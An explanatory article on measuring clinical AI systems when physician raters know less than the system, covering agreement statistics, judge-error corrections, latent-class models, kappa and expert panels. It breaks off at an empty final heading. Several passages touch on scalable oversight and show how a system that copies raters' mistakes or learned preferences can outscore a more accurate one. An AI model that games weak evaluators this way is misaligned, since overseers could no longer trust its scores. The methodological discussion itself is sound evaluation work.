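# Evaluating expert-level AI judgement when the raters are weaker than the system

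## Judging answers the raters could not have given

People usually evaluate an AI system by having someone who knows the subject better mark its answers. This becomes unreliable when the system is better at the task than the raters, who may pass errors they cannot see and mark down correct answers they do not recognise. AI researchers study the problem under the name scalable oversight, which *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes as reliably supervising or evaluating a model on tasks beyond a human judge's own abilities. Much of the applied work concerns clinical decision-support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Physicians still do most of the marking, although AI now matches or beats them on many tests of medical reasoning.

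An invented case shows the difficulty. A woman arrives at an emergency department with a swelling face and throat but no hives or itching. Her notes mention bouts of unexplained abdominal pain and a brother with similar swellings. A decision-support tool recommends icatibant, a drug for hereditary angioedema (a rare inherited disorder that causes attacks of swelling). Three general physicians later mark this answer wrong because they take the swelling for an allergic reaction, which calls for adrenaline, an antihistamine and a steroid. A blood test then shows low levels of two proteins, C4 and C1 inhibitor, confirming that she has hereditary angioedema and that the tool was right.

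Allergy drugs do not work in hereditary angioedema, and mistaking it for an allergy can be fatal. *Consequences of Misdiagnosed and Mismanaged Hereditary Angioedema Laryngeal Attacks* (Moldovan, Bara and colleagues, 2018) describes four patients who suffocated after doctors failed to recognise or properly treat attacks in the throat. The three physicians may still be competent doctors, since giving allergy treatment is acceptable practice while the diagnosis is open, but they marked the tool wrongly.

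*Physician Awareness of Hereditary Angioedema* (Sevimli, Bayrak Durmaz and Altıner, 2026) surveyed 350 physicians at a Turkish teaching hospital. Almost all had heard of the disease, but only 34.0% knew that adrenaline is not a treatment for an acute attack, and only 30.9% could pick out the right blood tests. Years of experience made no difference to the scores. The figures are a rough guide, since they come from one hospital and fewer than half of the physicians invited took part. Taken at face value, they mean that a single rater would not know the fact about adrenaline 66% of the time. With three raters drawn independently from the same population, at least two would not know it about 73% of the time (0.66³ + 3 × 0.66² × 0.34), so a majority vote would make the marking slightly worse.

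The tool is the system under test, meaning the AI system whose judgement is being measured. A rater is a person or model that marks its answers. The physicians are weaker raters here because they would have done the task less well than the tool did. The reference standard is whatever the evaluators treat as the correct answer. In this case, the tool's answer gets no marks if the standard is the physicians' majority verdict and full marks if it is the blood test.

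Raters often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "names the likely diagnosis" or "recommends a drug that works in this disease". A rubric helps because advice in prose has no single correct wording to compare it with. The rater may also be an AI judge, a model that grades another system's answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI judge" for a model that applies stated criteria and whose verdicts then guide what people or software do.

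Two numbers describe how well a rater does:

- Sensitivity is the number of bad answers the rater flags, divided by all the bad answers.
- Specificity is the number of good answers the rater passes, divided by all the good answers.

Evaluating a judge requires both sensitivity and specificity, as a hypothetical example from Abou Mrad and colleagues shows. Clinicians have labelled 100 AI-written notes, five of them as unsafe. Judge A passes every note, while judge B flags all five unsafe notes and five safe ones. Each judge agrees with the clinicians on 95 notes, but only judge B would protect patients from the unsafe ones. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, compared with 100% and about 95% for judge B.

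In the angioedema case, the raters flagged a good answer, which is a failure of specificity. Clinicians also reject good advice from real tools. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians read images of the ear and then saw an AI recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 readings. They rejected the AI's advice in 104 of these, and their final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of those 104. Professors of otology did better than junior residents, but were still right in only 11 of their 26 rejections.

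### Three situations

What an evaluator can do about weaker raters depends on whether anything better than their opinion will ever turn up.

Sometimes the truth later becomes known, and raters can then check an answer against it even if they could not have given that answer themselves. A biopsy, for example, can show whether a lump is cancer. The American College of Surgeons' risk calculator predicts death and complications after surgery, and, as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, its builders could check it against what had happened to more than 1.4 million patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who got worse after first improving. The medical team suspected that the medication was not working. An AI model gave the correct diagnosis, which was heart inflammation linked to a history of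 lupus, an autoimmune disease.

Outcomes still have limits as a reference standard. Some come from charts that physicians wrote. For example, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) took the final diagnoses of 100 urgent-care patients from their records eight weeks after the visit. Outcomes are also known only for the treatment a patient received. If she recovers on one drug, nobody learns whether she would have recovered on the other.

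Some other questions have no later outcome to check answers against, but experts who know more than the raters do exist, though they are scarce or slow. The developers of one model that reads retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease validated it against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. This was expensive and covered only a fixed set of images. One vendor's documentation software now drafts notes for more than a million medical encounters a week, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues, and clinicians cannot read them all. Generalists or AI judges have to rate the notes instead, but specialists can still mark a sample to measure how far those ratings are wrong. Sandwiching experiments, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, also rely on experts being able to check the results.

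In the third situation, nobody is better than the system and no later outcome will show whether its answer was right. Marking by specialists is much weaker evidence here, because they are also weaker than the system. Medicine had a similar problem long before language models. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews methods for estimating a diagnostic test's accuracy when the gold standard, the trusted test it would normally be compared with, is missing or does not exist. These methods are a starting point, but they are unlikely to carry over unchanged because a language model produces paragraphs rather than a test result.

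One disease can fall into more than one of these situations. In the common forms of hereditary angioedema, the blood test settles the diagnosis. In a rarer form, both proteins are at normal levels, so doctors have to rely on clinical criteria, family history and a genetic test that finds a known mutation in only some patients. If the woman had had that form, the three physicians' mark might have stood until a specialist read her file.

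By the end of 2026, AI systems were well ahead of generalist physicians on hard written cases. In October, Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 complex published cases in a simulation, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). The correct diagnoses for those cases were already known, but other evaluations still relied on physicians to judge the answers. The magazine Reason reported that an April 2026 study in *Science* compared an OpenAI model with two attending physicians on emergency cases and had two other attending physicians judge the answers without knowing their source.

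### Checking an answer and producing one

A rater who could not have produced an answer can sometimes still check it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares the work of checking an answer with the work of producing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it does people any good would take years. Preparing an answer key, or a good set of tests for a piece of code, can make checking quick.

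The P ≠ NP conjecture in computer science gives some support to the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one, but only for problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. NP is, roughly, the class of such problems, and the conjecture is that some of them are much harder to solve than to check. This doesn't tell us whether a treatment plan is easier to check than to produce, because nothing guarantees that a plan can be checked quickly.

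A second model can also make checking easier. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, gives the example of code in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are not good at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily decide whether it is one. The same holds for the woman with the swollen throat. *Could it be hereditary angioedema?* lists three strong indicators of the disease: past recurrent abdominal pain or swelling, a family history, and no response to allergy drugs. If the tool answers only "icatibant", the raters have to recall a rare disease unaided. If it had also set out the clues in her notes and named the blood test, they could have looked up the disease and ordered the test, and they might well have passed the answer.

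*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers limited experimental support for the idea. Three models wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions step by step. The share of steps on which a model's verdict matched that of human annotators was consistently higher than the share of steps that were correct. The researchers took this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But a model that approved every step would match the annotators on exactly the correct steps, so its two shares would be equal. The result therefore shows that the models checked better than if they had approved everything, but not that they caught most of their errors.

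*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, distinguishes bounded from unbounded checks. Checking a solution by substituting it into the equation is bounded and takes little effort. Deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve is the right model for a growth process is unbounded. Whoever checks that choice must be about as competent as the person who built the model, and often more competent, because a plausible mistake is easier to avoid than to spot. Clinical advice needs both kinds of check. Software can check the arithmetic of a dose against a fixed rule, but no such rule covers whether the advice as a whole is sound.

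One reason is that an answer may leave out something important. Suppose the tool correctly recommends icatibant but does not mention that the woman takes an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood-pressure drug that can set off attacks. Every sentence in the answer is true, so a rater who checks them one by one will pass it. To notice the omission, the rater must already know that ACE inhibitors can set off attacks, and only 38.6% of the physicians Sevimli and colleagues surveyed knew this.

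AI judges are markedly bad at noticing omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in clinical notes and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact version, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when they had added or altered something, and 0.50 to 0.63 when they had removed a fact. They attribute the difference to omissions leaving no text to point at. Detection improved, but only partly, when the model first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, which replaces an open question with a series of closed ones. It is less clear whether people share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, but *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites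 simulation studies to suggest that omissions may be particularly difficult for reviewers to identify.

Judgement calls are a different problem because there may be no fact to check. Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, had critical-care physicians review 20 AI recommendations about which of two kinds of breathing support to give. The physicians found 19 of the 20 consistent with clinical guidelines but agreed with only 13. Errors probably explain part of the gap, since the physicians noted mistakes in 11 cases. But a patient can have reasons for either treatment, and a physician who disagrees in such a case may be marking the tool down over a preference. Rubrics can have the same problem. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined a benchmark that scores AI health answers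 against rubrics. It found that physicians disagreed more over criteria with more normative wording, although wording and length together explained very little of the disagreement.

Other answers contain errors that take rare knowledge to spot. Suppose the tool in this case instead recommended adrenaline and a steroid for a patient with confirmed hereditary angioedema. The error is dangerous but looks like ordinary good practice. The physicians who rejected the right answer would probably approve this one, and for the same reason. Reading it more carefully would not help them much, because nothing in the text looks odd.

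### Weaker at which task

A rater who is weaker than an AI system at one task may be stronger at another. The physician Andrew Parsons, in *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good at Diagnosing Health Problems*, describes two 68-year-old men, Marcus and Tomás, with the same slow-growing prostate cancer and the same choice between immediate treatment and close monitoring. Marcus is otherwise healthy and cannot bear to live with an untreated cancer, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which threatens him sooner than the tumour does, and he once saw a friend left diminished by radiation. His doctor recommends monitoring. An AI system might have read the biopsies better than either man's doctor but been worse at judging what each man could tolerate.

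The measurements support Parsons's argument only in part. Brodeur and colleagues had patients chat with AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, before an urgent-care visit. Blinded clinicians then rated the diagnoses and management plans of both AMIE and the primary care physicians. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but they rated the physicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The physicians had met the patients and could read AMIE's chat beforehand, so they had more information than AMIE. On written cases, the physicians' advantage can disappear. The April study in *Science* included five vignettes about what to do next, and Reason reported that the OpenAI model averaged 89% on them and physicians 34%. But a vignette contains only what its author chose to write down,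 so it can leave out the kind of knowledge Tomás's doctor had from years of looking after him.

An evaluator can therefore assign different rubric items to different raters. For the woman with angioedema, the evaluator should use the blood test or an allergist's judgement to determine whether icatibant was the right drug. Her family doctor may never have seen the disease, but may still be the best person to say whether she could manage the injections at home.

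## What agreement with an imperfect rater measures

Evaluations of clinical AI often report how frequently a system's answers match a rater's. On a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has hereditary angioedema, a short formula shows what that figure means. Let s be the system's accuracy (the share of cases it gets right), r the rater's accuracy, and A the share of cases on which they agree. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning that the rater is no more likely to be wrong where the system is wrong than anywhere else, then

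A = sr + (1 − s)(1 − r)

Agreement with a rater measures how closely a system matches the rater's judgements, including the wrong ones. If a rater is right 85% of the time, a system that is right 95% of the time agrees with the rater on 81.5% of cases (0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15). A perfect system agrees on 85%, because it disagrees whenever the rater is wrong. A system that is right only 85% of the time but makes exactly the rater's mistakes, perhaps because it learned from that rater's past decisions, agrees on 100%. An evaluator who ranked the three systems by agreement would therefore put the least accurate one first.

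The 85% system can overtake the 95% system on agreement without copying all of the rater's errors. Whether or not the errors are independent, A = s + r − 1 + 2e, where e is the share of cases on which the system and the rater are both wrong. The 85% system moves ahead once e passes 5.75%, at which point it shares about 38% of its errors with the rater. If the errors were independent, it would share 15%. The larger overlap seems plausible for a model that learned medicine largely from what physicians have written.

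Medical statisticians know both effects from work on diagnostic tests. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, a classifier commonly looks less accurate than it is when its errors are independent of the reference standard's, and more accurate when the two sets of errors are strongly correlated. Tests for campylobacter, a gut infection, show how a good test can look less accurate than it is. Bacterial culture, the traditional reference, misses some infections but almost never reports one that isn't there. If a newer test finds an infection that culture missed, the comparison counts it as a false positive. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* re-estimated the accuracy of five tests on 623 patient samples without treating culture as the truth. Using culture as the reference had understated the sensitivity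 and specificity of all the newer tests.

Sending only the disagreements to a better expert doesn't solve the problem. Even if that expert is always right, the independent 95% system would score 95.75%, because nobody rechecks the 0.75% of cases where the system and the rater are both wrong. The copying system would score 100%, since it never disagrees with the rater. Statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution, and FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* includes a worked example of the problems with this practice. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that reviewers also recheck a random sample of the agreements.

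### Correcting for the rater's errors

An evaluator who knows the rater's accuracy can solve the formula for the system's:

s = (A + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

With A = 0.815 and r = 0.85, this gives the correct 0.95. But r is usually a guess. An evaluator who assumed r = 0.90 would get 0.89 and conclude that the system was slightly worse than the rater. Assuming r = 0.80 gives an impossible 1.025. The result exceeds 1 whenever A is greater than r, which suggests that the rater is better than assumed or that the errors overlap, though in a small sample it could also be luck. Dividing by 2r − 1 also magnifies sampling error. With 200 cases, a margin of 5.4 percentage points on the agreement becomes 7.7 points on the accuracy, and as r approaches 50% the estimate becomes useless.

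A single r also hides the fact that a rater may recognise good answers well but miss bad ones. The general correction therefore uses sensitivity and specificity separately. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For marked answers, with P as the share of answers the rater passes, it becomes

s = (P + sensitivity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

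The earlier formula is the special case in which sensitivity and specificity both equal r. Shared errors lower the sensitivity, because raters pass the bad answers they would have given too. For the system that copies every mistake, the rater's sensitivity is 0% and specificity is 100%. The denominator is then zero, so no correction is possible.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to AI judges. They count a correct answer as the positive result, so their "sensitivity" is the share of good answers passed. Their running example is a judge that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. It would pass 60% of answers from a system that is right half the time and 87% from one that is right 95% of the time, shrinking a 45-point gap to 27 points. The correction recovers both true figures if the judge's error rates are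 known.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate those rates from a calibration set of answers that people have also marked. This can cancel the advantage of a cheap judge. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time and people mark 100 good and 100 bad answers for calibration. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives the corrected estimate a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, however many more answers the judge marks. If people had simply marked 200 of the system's answers, the margin would have been about 5.5 points.

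For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, their condition implies that both must exceed about 85% before the correction can beat direct marking with the same number of human labels. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer, none of the seven judges Lee and colleagues examined was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

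*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's error rates to decide whether a system's failure rate is below a set limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. The judge would flag 14% of the answers from a system right at the limit (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), so the evaluator should certify a system only if the judge flags clearly less than 14% of its answers.

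How many fewer depends on how well the evaluator knows the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge marks 10,000 answers, the calibration set has 95 good answers and 5 bad ones, and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of certifying a system that fails too often. Feng and colleagues' rule then certifies the system only if the judge flags less than about 9% of its answers. Even a flawless system would usually miss this cut-off, because the judge flags 10% of good answers. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would be about 13.4% and a flawless system would pass easily. Feng and colleagues call this loss the oracle gap. Having people mark 100 of the system's answers would work better here, since a system that fails 5% of the time has less than a 1% chance of producing 100 answers without a failure.

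Both methods treat the human labels as the truth, and Feng and colleagues warn that their certificate holds only relative to those labels. This is a serious limit when the raters are weaker than the system. If the three physicians who mistook angioedema for an allergy had labelled the calibration set, the corrected score would estimate how often physicians like them would approve of the system. The correction is useful when the labels come from a better source, such as biopsies or specialists who know more than the system.

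The judge's error rates must also be the same on the system under test as on the calibration set. They may not be when the new system is better, because its remaining errors may be harder to see. For example, a judge might catch 90% of an older system's bad answers and pass 90% of its good ones. If a newer system is right 90% of the time but the judge catches only half of its mistakes, the judge passes 86% of its answers. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimated accuracy of 95%, so the evaluator would conclude that the system makes half as many errors as it does.

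Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this bias for AI agents. They cite an earlier analysis in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successful runs among the shortest third of runs, but only 18–48% among the longest. In their own partly simulated test with four agents, the correction was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also identifies this bias in comparisons between models.

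Ameur and colleagues prefer a random audit as the remedy. People mark a random share of each agent's runs, and the evaluator uses the difference between their marks and the judge's to correct the total. Because the runs are chosen at random, the estimate stays unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes. In the same test, the audit kept the bias below 0.3 points. But it still requires auditors who can tell good runs from bad ones.

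### Estimating accuracy without known answers

When nobody has correct answers even for a calibration set, latent-class models estimate the raters' accuracy from their pattern of agreement alone. These models treat whether each answer is good or bad as a hidden ("latent") fact. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979.

The idea is easiest to see if each rater is equally accurate on good and bad answers. When two raters make independent errors, the agreement formula can be rearranged as

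2A − 1 = (2r₁ − 1)(2r₂ − 1)

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies, so we can calculate the accuracies without knowing any correct answers. If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%, then (2r₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3.

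Dawid and Skene's model gives each rater a separate sensitivity and specificity. A computer can start from the majority vote, estimate each rater's error rates against it, recount the votes with more weight on the better raters, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. Ameur and colleagues show that three judges with independent errors are enough to determine all the error rates, but two generally are not.

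The calculation has two solutions, with right and wrong answers swapped. In the example, 0.64 is also the square of −0.8, which would make rater 1 right only 10% of the time. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits the model to AI judges, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. This works if the majority is usually right, but it would choose the wrong solution for a test made up mostly of rare diseases that general physicians misdiagnose.

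Shared errors are a more common problem. Consider an allergist who is right 95% of the time and two general physicians who are each right 70% of the time. If the general physicians made independent errors, they would agree with each other on 58% of cases. But they trained in the same way and make many of the same mistakes, so they agree on 90%. Each agrees with the allergist on 68%. From these figures, the same equations estimate the allergist's accuracy at about 70% and the general physicians' at about 95%, almost exactly the reverse of the truth. An AI system that is better than its raters would be in the allergist's position if an evaluator included it in the statistical model.

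AI judges make overlapping errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Combining the models' answers with Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7% of the items right, slightly worse than a simple majority vote (72.0%). On three other datasets, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other.

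Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if the judges' errors may overlap in any way, their votes are consistent with any true accuracy from 0% to 100%, however many models vote. Outside knowledge of the judges can narrow this range. For example, an evaluator may know that a judge passes at least 90% of good answers and flags at least 90% of bad ones. If the judge passes 80% of all answers, the paper's bounds put the system's true accuracy between 78% and 89%.

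A compromise is to build suspected overlaps in the raters' errors into the statistical model. The campylobacter study did this for three tests that used the same laboratory technique, and that version of the model fitted the data best. But the evaluator still has to know which raters are likely to share errors. This is hard to guess for AI judges, since the three pairs with the most similar errors in Kohli's panel each combined models from different families.

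### Kappa and rare failures

Many evaluations try none of these corrections and report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance. Its formula is

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where C is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept the same overall share of passes and flags but handed them out at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The adjustment matters when failures are rare. Besides judge A, which passes every note, and judge B, which catches all the unsafe ones, the 100-note example from Abou Mrad and colleagues includes a judge that misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms, first when 50 notes are unsafe and then when only five are. The counts give these results:

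| Case | Unsafe notes | Agreement | Sensitivity | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five misses, five false alarms | 50 | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five misses, five false alarms | 5 | 90% | 0% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Judge A | 5 | 95% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Judge B | 5 | 95% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Unlike plain agreement, kappa distinguishes the two judges that catch nothing from useful ones, but it can also make a good judge look mediocre. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 when half the notes are unsafe, but only 0.43 when 5% are. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox of high agreement and low kappa in 1990.

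AC1, Gwet's alternative coefficient, estimates chance agreement differently and avoids the drop. In this example, however, it again fails to reveal the missed failures and even puts judge A slightly ahead of judge B. No single coefficient is enough here, which is why Abou Mrad and colleagues ask for the full table of counts. They would also replace sensitivity and specificity with "positive and negative percent agreement" if the clinicians' labels are not good enough to serve as a reference standard, because these terms don't imply that either side is right.

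Kappa doesn't correct for imitation. If yes and no are equally common, a system that copies a rater who is right 85% of the time has a kappa of 1 with that rater, while a system that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the rater's, has a kappa of only 0.63.

### Comparing the system with the experts' own disagreement

A system's disagreement with experts is hard to interpret unless we know how much the experts disagree with each other. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists judged whether an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Agreement among the urologists was only slight to fair, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist served as the reference.

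The discrepancy ratio takes this into account by dividing the system's average disagreement with the experts by the experts' average disagreement with each other. A ratio of 1 means the system differs from the experts as much as they differ from each other, and a lower ratio means it differs less.

If errors are independent, an evaluator can detect a system that is better than its raters by dividing the rate at which the system disagrees with the experts by the rate at which the experts disagree with each other. Two experts who are each right 85% of the time disagree on 25.5% of cases. A system that is right 95% of the time disagrees with each of them on 18.5%, giving a ratio of 0.73, and a perfect system gets 0.59. The ratio falls below 1 exactly when the system is more accurate than the experts, so the evaluator does not need to know how accurate they are.

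The measure becomes less informative as the experts get worse. If they are right 60% of the time, a perfect system scores 0.83 and a coin toss scores 1.04, so you need a large sample to tell good systems from bad ones.

It fails altogether when the experts share errors. If every expert is wrong on the same 10% of cases, perhaps because they all learned the same outdated rule, and makes individual mistakes on another 5%, each is right 85% of the time, but any two of them disagree on only 9.4% of cases. A system that always gives the majority answer is wrong on 10% of cases and gets a ratio of 0.53. A perfect system gets 1.59, which makes it look worse than any of the experts.

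## Expert panels as the reference

Evaluators who don't trust a single rater usually recruit several. In diagnostic research, when no single test is reliable enough to be the reference standard, researchers use an expert panel, a group of specialists who decide each patient's diagnosis from all the available information. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies that used such panels. Of the 63 that reported panel size, 29 had two members and 18 had three, which the reviewers considered low for diagnoses hard enough to need a panel. Only 14 of the 81 studies fully reported who sat on the panel, what information the members saw and how they reached decisions.

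### Building a panel

Together, the panel's members should cover every field relevant to the question. Bertens and colleagues also advise using the same members for every patient where possible, and an odd number of members if the panel will vote. For the woman with the swollen throat, the panel would need an allergist or immunologist, because more general physicians would probably repeat the mistake the first three made.

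Little direct evidence shows that raters agree more when they grade cases in their own specialty. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* found no such effect, but it relied on guesses about each physician's specialty, based on the cases they had graded. Agreement is also the wrong test of matching, since two allergists could disagree often on allergy cases and still be right more often than two general physicians.

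Evaluators then have to decide what the panel sees. If the members see the result of the test under study, they may rely on it and make the test look more accurate than it is, which is called incorporation bias. The same thing can happen with an AI system when experts read its answer before writing their own. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a disorder of the tube that links the middle ear to the throat, shows one way to avoid this bias. Six experts worked in two groups of three from summaries of each patient's history, examination and hearing tests. The researchers withheld the results of the tests under study, except for one that clinics already use routinely. They also had both groups judge 20 of the same patients to see whether the groups agreed.

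Withholding information from the panel can itself cause mistakes. Two studies in the review by Bertens and colleagues dealt with this by having the panel decide twice, first without the test result and then with it. The method would suit evaluations of AI systems well. An expert who changes her mind after reading the system's answer has either learned something or accepted an error, and evaluators can look into those cases.

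Each member should also write down a verdict before hearing anyone else's. Evaluators can then combine the verdicts by vote or ask the members to discuss them. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts diagnosed 11 written cases of suspected neurodegenerative disease. Their average degree of consensus was 52% before they met and 94% afterwards. Their average confidence was 85% before the meeting and did not rise. Discussion can bring out a fact that one member missed, but it can also spread the opinion of whoever argues best, and evaluators can't tell from the rise in consensus which of these happened.

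Adjudication by a further expert requires less reading than having three members judge every case. Two members read every case, and a third reads only those on which the first two disagree. If the third doesn't know the others' verdicts, the outcome is always the same as a majority vote of three. If each member is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the third would have to read only 25.5% of the cases.

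Evaluators should keep each panel member's verdict, whatever the method. A reader who sees only the final verdict cannot tell a unanimous panel from one that split two to one, or check whether the outvoted member was the only specialist in the disease. Bertens and colleagues found that only 29 of the 81 studies reported how they had handled disagreements.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose three panel members are each right 85% of the time on yes/no questions and make independent errors. All three are right on 61.4% of cases (0.85³) and exactly two on another 32.5% (3 × 0.85² × 0.15), so the majority is right 93.9% of the time. With five such members, the majority would be right 97.3% of the time.

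Shared errors remove most of this gain. Suppose instead that an outdated rule makes all three members wrong on the same 10% of cases, as in the earlier example. To be right on 85% of all cases, each member must be right on 94.4% of the remaining cases (0.85 / 0.90). The majority is then right on 99.1% of those, or 89.2% of all cases. Adding two more members of the same kind raises this only to 89.9%, and adding any number of them cannot raise it above 90%.

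Unanimity also becomes a poor sign that the panel is right when its members share errors. About one in 180 unanimous verdicts is wrong if errors are independent, but about one in nine is wrong if the members share errors on 10% of cases. Adjudication doesn't catch these errors because, like discrepant resolution, it reviews only disagreements. An AI system that gets these cases right is marked wrong, and the records contain no dissent that might prompt a second look.

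A majority vote can even make a panel less accurate than its best member. The allergist from the earlier example is right 95% of the time. If she votes with two general physicians who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 88.9% of the time, even if all their errors are independent, because the general physicians sometimes outvote her when she is right. On a question within her field, the evaluator would do better to use her verdict alone.

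### When several answers are defensible

This arithmetic assumes that each case has one right answer, but many treatment decisions don't. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a 63-year-old man with stage IIIA lung cancer that surgeons could probably remove. Some clinicians would give him drug treatment and then operate, while others would prefer chemotherapy and radiotherapy together. They may have read the same scans and trials but weigh the side effects or the patient's goals differently.

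Zhou and colleagues also cite a Japanese study in which 12 boards of cancer specialists each assessed the same 50 simulated cases. On average, a board's recommendations matched a centrally agreed answer in 62% of cases, and less often when the evidence was weak. If that answer were the only one allowed, a typical board would be marked wrong on 38% of the cases. Some of those would be real mistakes, since Zhou and colleagues do not think every divergent recommendation is equally good, but the score alone is not enough to tell how many.

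A single reference answer can also rank the worse of two systems higher. Suppose two treatments are equally defensible in 30 of 100 cases, and the answer key lists only one. One system always recommends a defensible treatment and happens to choose the listed one in half of those 30 cases, so it scores 85. Another system gets seven of the other 70 cases wrong but has learned the panel's preferences, so it picks the listed treatment in all 30 and scores 93.

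Evaluators can partly separate errors from defensible differences by looking at what resolves a disagreement. If an expert changes her verdict after seeing a test result she had missed, the disagreement came from an error. Evaluators can also show an expert the same case twice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites a study of breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, in which pathologists agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. People who contradict themselves that often are not expressing a settled difference in judgement. A third check is to ask each expert whether the other's answer would be acceptable, even if she wouldn't choose it herself.

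HealthBench (2025), the benchmark that scores AI health answers against physician-written rubrics, is the largest body of evidence on the causes of such disagreement. In one part of it, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements about whether an answer met a given criterion. They split on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of question, answer and criterion. Other physicians had separately labelled many of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

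| Kind of uncertainty in the question | Graders disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Disagreement was thus about twice as high when information was missing, but almost no higher than usual when the medical question was genuinely ambiguous. This seems to conflict with the cancer boards' results, but the boards chose treatments, while the HealthBench physicians judged whether an answer met a written criterion. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer explained the risks of both options.

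It is worth filling in missing facts before asking a panel to judge, but this would not remove most disagreement, because the labels explained only about 3% of the variation. About 94% of the HealthBench combinations had just two graders, so most disagreements were ties. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* suggests keeping the full set of verdicts in such cases, so that readers can distinguish an answer that every physician rejected from one that a minority supported.

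Zhou and colleagues would keep single reference answers for questions with a stable truth, such as the stage of a cancer, and accept several answers for open treatment decisions. At least two clinicians would then score how the system reached its advice in six areas, including its use of evidence and of the patient's preferences. Answers with unsafe advice or invented evidence would fail whatever their total score. This is fairer to a system that chooses a less common but reasonable treatment. However, the clinicians still have to know that the treatment is reasonable, and the three physicians who rejected icatibant would have judged that advice unsafe and failed it.

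### Two panels with opposite rankings

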